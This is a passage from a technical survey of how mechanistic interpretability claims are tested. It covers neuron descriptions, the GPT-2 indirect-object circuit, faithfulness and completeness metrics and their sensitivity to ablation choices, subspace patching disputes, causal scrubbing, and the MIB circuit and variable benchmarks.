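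In a companion study from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which neurons drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped its activity by function. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated ones.

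AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers scored in several ways.

- *Detection.* A judge model read the description and said whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then supplied activations predicted from the description. For strong activations this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
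- *Input synthesis.* A model used the description to write new text, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation improves on the correlation score of 2023 because it measures whether a description's errors matter to the model. Input synthesis tests descriptions outside the corpus that suggested them, which partly addresses the concern about datasets. The 95% detection result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the description "Colorado" can separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responds only to Colorado's ski resorts. Distinguishing that neuron from one for Utah would be harder. Tigges and colleagues also find that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken, although they argue that weak activations have less influence on the model.

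Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already returned to neurons in January, reporting in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis for describing a model as autoencoder features.

### How other researchers responded

Some readers called Cammarata's essay a landmark, but others were unimpressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind the stricter tests of 2023, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

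In a November reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if one sentence could describe each neuron perfectly, a complete account of one token predicted by the largest model would take hundreds of thousands of sentences. An explanation of a particular behaviour might need far fewer.

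inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's result looks less striking when the count includes a "shared expert" that processes every token and that Goodfire had left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way tokens had been sorted before they reached them. These are objections to the claim about sparsity. The claim that 90% of poles have one main job awaits a labelling study, which inneratom-ai has announced.

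In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) again raised the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had described. The reply asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on, and proposed trying gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text may be weak evidence about the cases that matter most. testingthewaters also suggested a simple baseline, which is to check whether readers learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from the prompt.

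A description can also be accurate about a neuron's inputs but miss its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". When they examined outputs across a sample of cases, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer.

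*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

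## Evidence from interventions on a single circuit

Researchers measure how part of a network affects the output by changing activations inside the model and observing the result. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) did this for a circuit in GPT-2 Small. Other researchers have often retested its claim, which makes it a good case for judging this kind of evidence.

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

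Wang and colleagues scored the model with *logits*, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The logit difference is the score for the right name ("Mary") minus the score for the wrong one ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task. The two figures may not be comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name beat the wrong one, even if a third word scored higher than both.

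### Tracing the answer back through the heads

Activation patching works here as it did with the prompts about France and Italy, except that the stored activations come from a sentence with no right answer. This counterfactual sentence has the same template as the original but three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi, so no name occurs twice. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one head's output with its stored value. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model's answer depended on information from that head.

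The replacement affects everything later in the network, so a fall doesn't show whether the head influences the answer directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*, which changes a head's output only along the routes to a chosen later part of the network. They began with the heads that directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. They sorted the heads they found into seven groups.

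- *Name Mover Heads* copy a name to the output. At the last word, these three heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average.
- *S-Inhibition Heads* steer the Name Movers away from the subject, "John". When the researchers patched all four, the Name Movers attended more to "John".
- *Duplicate Token Heads* detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
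- *Induction Heads* supply the same position by another route.
- *Previous Token Heads* provide information that the Induction Heads need.
- *Negative Name Mover Heads* lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.
- *Backup Name Mover Heads* copy the name if the ordinary Name Movers stop working.

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This shows that interventions are generally hard to interpret, because the network may respond to the damage. If removing a head has little effect, the head may be unimportant, or another head may be compensating for its removal.

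A successful patch shows only that the output depends on an activation, not what information the activation carries, so the names of the groups rest on further evidence. For example, the researchers calculated what each Name Mover would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers had less evidence for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and they list checks that they didn't have time to run. They also did not analyse the MLPs, although disabling all the MLPs after the first makes the model fail at the task.

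### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues *ablated* every head outside it, meaning they replaced each head's output with a value that carries no information about the answer. They used the head's average output over the three-name sentences, which preserves what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes what differs, such as the names.

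They then applied three tests. *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. A more general formula also takes account of the score that remains when everything is ablated:

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Here F(C) is the score of the circuit, F(M) that of the full model and F(∅) that of the fully ablated model. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 3.4, 4 and 1. The faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 80%. Dividing 3.4 by 4 would give 85%, because that includes the score the model gets even when fully ablated. If the circuit scored 4.6, perhaps because it left out heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, its faithfulness would be 120%. The ideal is 100%, so a higher figure is also a mismatch. In the indirect-object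 task the two calculations should nearly agree. Only attention heads can bring the names to the last word, so a model without them should favor neither name, and F(∅) should be close to zero. MIB, the 2025 leaderboard, computes faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and uses areas under the resulting curve.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and a researcher finds only one. That route is faithful by itself, but if the researcher removes it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of parts, K, from both and measured

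incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

There are too many possible sets to try them all. When the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the incompleteness was small. When they chose parts one at a time to maximize the incompleteness, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit does not include.

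*Minimality* asks whether every part of the circuit is needed. For each part v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v as well makes a difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every part passed, but some contributed only about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit, without the Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit they published. The simpler completeness tests showed that it lacked important parts, but the two circuits did about equally badly on the most demanding test. A high faithfulness score therefore can't show that a circuit is the right one, and other researchers have since proved that several circuits can satisfy the same criteria.

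Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model detects repetition, and it doesn't depend on the method used to ablate the heads. It is weaker evidence for the particular circuit because, as the researchers concede, someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

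### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, investigated how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the circuit and how much on the design of the experiment. A researcher has to choose which units to treat as parts, whether to ablate whole parts or the connections between them, what values to substitute, and at which token positions. The researcher also has to choose whether to damage a working run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

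They then kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the test.

| Change from the original test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Substitute activations from individual sentences instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate heads at every position, including those where the circuit uses them | Lower |
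| Compute the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each sentence | Substantially higher |

The last change, to the order of dividing and averaging, can also affect the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues also described their circuit in terms of connections at specific positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which matches the description better, the median score was well over 100%.

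Even under one method, scores varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is tiny. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others. An explanation of how the model handles each sentence would have to match the model more closely on individual sentences.

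Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If a researcher sets the outputs of the other heads to zero, the circuit has to determine both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. If the researcher substitutes average outputs, those averages already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which one. The correct circuit also depended on the ablation in a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. One connection carried only information about token positions, so it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when the substitute came from another input, where the positions were the same. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to search for circuits and to define the correct one, all three automatic search methods they tried recovered it exactly.

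Researchers can compare the faithfulness of circuits by agreeing on an ablation, just as ImageNet competitors agreed on top-5 error. Faithfulness percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same methods.

### Three formal tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the percentage with statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails. The three strictest tests correspond roughly to the original criteria.

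- *Equivalence.* On a random sentence, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The researchers allowed a margin of 10 percentage points on either side of one half.
- *Independence.* After the circuit is gone, the rest of the network should do no better on sentences that the full model finds easy than on those it finds hard.
- *Minimality.* Each connection should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate how much irrelevant connections matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed pieces of them.

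Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three. A circuit with 87% of the model's average score will probably score lower than the model on most sentences, so its failure on equivalence is unsurprising. The minimality result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, whose test was easier to pass. They counted a head as necessary if it mattered after they had removed other heads, whereas Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit. Shi and colleagues also found that they could delete about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness.

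The circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Wang and colleagues had clearly found parts of the model that matter for the task, even if their circuit did not exactly match the set of parts the model uses.

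These verdicts also depend on how the ablation is done. Shi and colleagues took their settings from ACDC, an automatic circuit-search program, rather than from the original paper. When they replaced activations with those from altered sentences, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This strange result disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

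### A patch that worked through a dormant pathway

A head's output contains many kinds of information, so researchers also try to patch a single direction within it. In this task, a natural candidate is the one that encodes whether "John" comes first or second in the opening clause. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer in the expected way without revealing how the model normally works.

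If a and b are the activations for two sentences, and v is a direction of length 1, patching from the first sentence into the second gives

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

This replaces only the component of b along v. Distributed alignment search finds v by adjusting it until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals x, and only the third value contributes to it. The first value varies with the input but is multiplied by 0. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

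Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 because the difference in the first value has made the second value, which the network never uses without patching, nonzero. The result wrongly suggests that v carries the input through the network.

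The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They searched for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the component that no later part of the model can read. Patching the entire MLP increased the logit difference by 8%. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Some saliency maps similarly changed little when a model's weights were randomized.

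In the residual stream after layer 8, the same search found a direction that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Removing the component that the Name Movers can't read lowered the reduction only to 127.5%. Patching a direction can therefore locate real information, if researchers check which component produces the effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and think these cases reflect how networks spread information across their activations. They applied the check to the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the component that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this from 5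 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would also count as an illusion by this standard.

The counterexample is less decisive than it seems, because it doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Rescaling it restores the output to 5. But rescaling the misleading direction produces exactly the same vector, so it also gives 5. This network therefore can't show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones.

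Wu and colleagues also interpret the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. By their account, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the logit difference, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters when several parts contribute to one signal, since three such parts together would change the answer. The two groups agree on the measurements, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the main ones. The test on the entire MLP seems to deserve the most weight. If replacing all of a layer's activations doesn't move the answer towards the other name, the model probably doesn't normally track the names' positions in that layer.

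The reply also reports results that only partly fit the original account of the heads. Leaving out the two S-Inhibition Heads in layer 8 weakened the position signal more than leaving out any others, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But patching a direction in only those two heads produced the expected answer less than 20% of the time, and good results required patching nearly all the heads in the layer. The named heads may contribute most to a task that many heads share.

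### Causal scrubbing

Most of these tests measure which parts matter. *Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work, describes a stricter method that also tests whether each part represents what it is supposed to.

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network.
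2. A program works backwards from the output. It replaces each matched activation with one from another input, chosen at random from those for which the explanation assigns the same value to that calculation.
3. The program replaces the unmatched activations with ones from arbitrary inputs.
4. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

For example, someone might claim that a part checks whether a number is greater than 3. Its activations for 5 and 8 should then be interchangeable, and if swapping them lowers performance, the part must depend on something else about the number. Someone might also claim that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the first "John". The program could then swap their outputs between any two sentences with the repeated name in the same place, whatever the names were. That claim should fail, because Wang and colleagues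 found that these heads also pass on some information about the name itself.

Redwood Research demonstrated causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance and on a two-layer language model. The method did not become a common standard, probably in part because it requires so much computation. It has to treat every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it is often intractable. It also requires a precise explanation of every calculation, while a faithfulness score requires only a list of the circuit's parts.

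Passing a causal scrubbing test also does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on artificial examples with known answers. It identified correct explanations and could measure how wrong others were, but some false ones passed. In these cases the replacements improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, so the average did not change. Reporting the results for each input would expose such cancellation, as it did for the indirect-object circuit.

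### Moving a head's activation into another prompt

If a head represents an instruction such as "add", its activation should have a similar effect in a different prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in June 2026 on three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The study separates four questions:

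- Does removing the head damage the behaviour?
- Can a probe read information about the task from its activation?
- Does restoring the activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
- Does moving the activation to another prompt transfer the computation?

One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to help add and subtract times. Removing a set of five heads that included it harmed performance on these prompts much more than on others, probes could read task information from the set, and restoring this head's activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its removal. Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose even more, by 1.338, when the activation came from a prompt that also required subtraction, so the activation was carrying something about the general context rather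 than the instruction to add.

None of the heads that Quirke put through the full test transferred a computation cleanly. That test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failure doesn't prove that no transferable signal exists. The method did transfer a known task signal into a prompt that didn't specify the task, raising the success rate from 26.7% to 80%, but the same signal could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. Quirke did not test MLPs or the GPT-2 circuit.

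Wang and colleagues had already done a similar experiment on one part of that circuit. They replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different, and the fall in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. As a control, they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, and the fall was less than 8% as large. The claim that these heads pass on a position therefore has better support than most claims about what a head does, at least within the 15 templates.

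## A common leaderboard for circuits and causal variables

Circuit studies had tested faithfulness in so many ways that nobody could tell from the published percentages which method finds better circuits. In 2025 Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and other researchers released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make such comparisons possible. They fixed the tasks, the models, the substitute activations and the scores, and invited anyone to submit results. They describe a benchmark as a claim about what matters to a field, and they chose two tracks, each with its own public leaderboard. One track tests methods for finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. The other tests methods for finding where the model holds a particular intermediate value, such as the digit it carries in a sum.

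### Tasks, models and a hidden test set

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the four tasks that both tracks use.

- Indirect object identification is the task about Mary and John.
- Arithmetic consists of adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- The multiple-choice questions contain their own answers. One states that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours.
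- ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, divided into easy and challenging ones.

The variable track also uses RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. This leaves 12 pairs in the circuit track, counting addition and subtraction separately.

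Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, so all competitors patch from the same altered prompts. Competitors look for circuits or variables on one set of prompts, tune their methods on a second and check them on a public test set. They then upload what they found, and the leaderboard scores it on private prompts. The private prompts for the indirect object task contain names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test prompts.

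This is close to the common task method, except that there is no answer key. The organisers have private prompts but no correct circuit for Llama, so they can only measure what happens when they intervene on the circuit that a competitor proposes. (MIB also includes one small network from InterpBench whose circuit is known.)

### Two scores for a circuit

A competitor in the circuit track submits a family of circuits, the smallest containing at most 0.1% of the model's connections, or edges, and the largest at most 50%. The circuits usually come from a single ranking of the edges by importance. A whole attention head or MLP counts as all of its outgoing edges, and half of its neurons count as half of each of those edges.

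If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and its ideal value is 0. The benchmark has both metrics because people want circuits for different reasons. For example, a circuit without the Negative Name Movers, which work against the correct answer, may have a faithfulness above 1. Someone looking for the parts that help a model do its task would count this as a success, but someone trying to explain everything the model does would count it as an error, because the full model includes the Negative Name Movers.

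Arad and colleagues report CMD values between 0.68 and 0.75 for random circuits, which gives a baseline for reading the other scores. These values are about what one would expect if faithfulness stayed near 0 until the circuit contained half the model and then rose steadily to 1, which would leave an area of 0.75 between the curve and 1.

Most of the serious competitors estimate the effect of patching each edge without actually patching it. Patching every edge exactly takes a separate run for each one. *Edge attribution patching* instead uses a gradient to estimate all the effects together:

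estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, and m is the logit difference. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′. Integrated-gradients versions relax this assumption by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values, as the saliency method of the same name does for images. The CMD scores below are from the private test set.

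| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average substitutes | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual substitutes | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
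| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Every method does far better than random edges, though on Llama they all do worst on the science questions. The second and third rows show the same method and differ only in the activations the search substitutes. Since MIB always scores circuits with counterfactual substitutes, a search that also uses them has an advantage. On GPT-2, using them reduces the CMD from 0.29 to 0.03. Miller and colleagues had seen something similar in their tiny transformer.

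The two scores for one method can also come from different circuits. On GPT-2, integrated gradients over inputs has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85. No single family of circuits could have both, because an average faithfulness of 1.85 means an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85. The mismatch probably arises because edge scores have signs. A researcher can fill a circuit with the edges that most help the right answer, which raises CPR, or with those that have the largest effect in either direction, which keeps the circuit closer to the full model.

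### Why exact patching can lose

Measuring each edge exactly did not always score better than estimating it with integrated gradients over inputs. On the indirect-object task, exact measurement had the higher CPR on GPT-2 (2.30 against 1.85) but the lower one on Qwen (1.21 against 1.63). It also scored lower on multiple choice with Qwen (0.85 against 1.16).

Exact patching measures the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model runs normally, but MIB removes most of the model at once. The two can give very different results if parts of the model compensate for each other, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do for the Name Movers.

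Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how much this matters. When they patched the Name Movers as a group, the effect was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, so ranking by these numbers would put the backups first. When they also held some later parts of the model at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups. A method that estimates single-edge effects badly might even score better because of its errors, while a method that tests many parts together has a more principled reason to score well.

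### Swapping one variable

In the other track, researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation and look for the activations that correspond to one of them. This approach is based on *causal abstraction*, a theory in which a simple procedure correctly describes a network at a high level if changing a step of the procedure has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

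Suppose the procedure for 17 + 25 is the one taught in school. Adding 7 and 5 gives 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens then add up to 4, and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we used that carry in the first sum, the tens would add up to 3 and the answer would be 32.

Replacing a value with the one it would have had on another input is an *interchange intervention*. On the network, this means patching the activations thought to hold the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25. If those activations hold the carry and nothing else, the model should now answer 32. This is a demanding prediction, because 32 is the answer to neither sum. Inserting too much could produce 77, the answer to the other problem. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is

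IIA = (pairs of prompts where the network gives the answer the procedure predicts) / (all pairs tested)

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, which Makelov and colleagues used to find single directions, can also patch several perpendicular directions together. It is supervised, adjusting the directions on training pairs until the patched model gives the answers that the procedure predicts. MIB compares DAS with methods that learn which individual neurons or sparse autoencoder features to swap. The crudest baseline swaps the entire activation. Arad and colleagues report these percentage accuracies, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in parentheses.

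| What is swapped | Continent of a city, Llama | Carry, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Position of the right choice, Gemma | Answer token, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) | 77 (93) | 94 (100) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) | 63 (84) | 86 (100) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) | 51 (65) | 80 (99) |
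| Entire activation | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) | 44 (77) | 77 (100) |

The average across layers shows whether a method works throughout the network, but every method's average is lower if the model holds the variable in only a few layers. The score at the best layer is more relevant to someone who wants to know where the variable is, but a high score there can be too easy to get. In the last column, swapping everything at the best layer also scores 100%, so the 100% for DAS doesn't show whether it can isolate a variable.

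DAS does best in most of these comparisons, but it has an advantage because its training objective is almost the same as the test. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since in both cases the method learns which units to swap. Autoencoder features are generally no better than neurons here, and often worse, although they are supposed to be better units.

MIB concludes that its results increase confidence that the field has made real progress. The circuit scores support this in a limited sense, because better ways of estimating an edge's effect produce circuits that behave more like the full model on prompts the competitors have not seen. The variable scores support it for DAS but not for sparse autoencoders, which the field had put much more effort into by then.

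### The shared task of 2025

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a public competition in 2025. Four teams submitted ten methods, with three teams in the circuit track and one in the variable track. ImageNet, by comparison, had 24 teams in the year after AlexNet. One of the circuit teams included Arad and Belinkov, who were also among the organisers. NIST's referees had no stake in any team's success, but the competition's private prompts and automatic scoring make a conflict of interest less likely to affect the results.

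That team noticed that an edge can seem to help on some prompts and hurt on others. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges that helped, then filled the rest with the edges that had the largest effects in either direction. Their CMD was among the best on most of the model-task pairs they entered, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

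The other two circuit teams published papers under the shared title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods, either by merging their edge scores or by using a fast method to initialize a slower one. Using both approaches together gave the best CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task, 2.43. Brunello, Sassella and Carman (2025) scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method recovered the known indirect-object circuit and was among the best on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02. But its CMD for the same task on Qwen was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random edges.

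Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. The ranking is even harder to interpret because Mondorf and colleagues reported results for only three model-task pairs, and the leaderboard doesn't account for running time. Parts of the benchmark were also close to saturation. Standard methods already had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2's indirect-object task, so the entrants who reached 0.02 had little room to improve.

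The only team in the variable track added non-linear transformations to DAS. Its simpler version raised the layer averages for the three RAVEL variables on Llama from 75, 58 and 63 to 84, 70 and 72, but scored 53 on the carry variable, against 54 for DAS. The more elaborate version beat DAS by a few points on multiple choice, but each test set for that task has only 50 questions, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

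Even the large gains on RAVEL are hard to interpret. A flexible enough transformation can seem to find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain, by learning to compute it. Probes have the same weakness. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that these methods find variables the model uses. One such control would be to train the transformation on a network with random weights, which Adebayo and colleagues used to test saliency maps.

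### The highest score in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using MIB to check new methods, as capabilities researchers use their own benchmarks. Arora and colleagues needed a reliable way to trace influence through a model for their January study of neurons, so they used MIB to test a gradient method with altered rules for passing credit backwards. On Llama, the method had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

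A much larger jump came in September, when Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reached first place on the circuit leaderboard with *Matryoshka attribution*. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives every part of the model a score. It then repeatedly picks a random number k, keeps the k parts with the highest scores, largely replaces the others with their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the right answer. The resulting circuits fit inside one another like Russian dolls, hence the name.

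An average CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits preferred the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full models did. Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high value at one size can hide low values at others. The score also depends mostly on large circuits. Of the ten sizes at which MIB measures faithfulness, those from 20% to 100% of the model account for 80% of the area under the faithfulness curve, while those up to 1% account for less than 1%.

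They therefore added a compactness score, which counts how often the right answer beats the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka attribution scored higher than integrated gradients or close behind, depending on which parts of the model they ranked. Its advantage doesn't come entirely from the flaws in CPR, but it is much smaller when measured by compactness.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues retested Matryoshka attribution in October on MIB's public test set, using released circuits made of whole heads and MLPs rather than the edge circuits that lead the leaderboard. Most of the method's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. They also summed 1 minus CMD over the 12 pairs, so a perfect score would be 12. Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0, which is an average CMD of about 0.92, and their own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1, an average of about 0.24.

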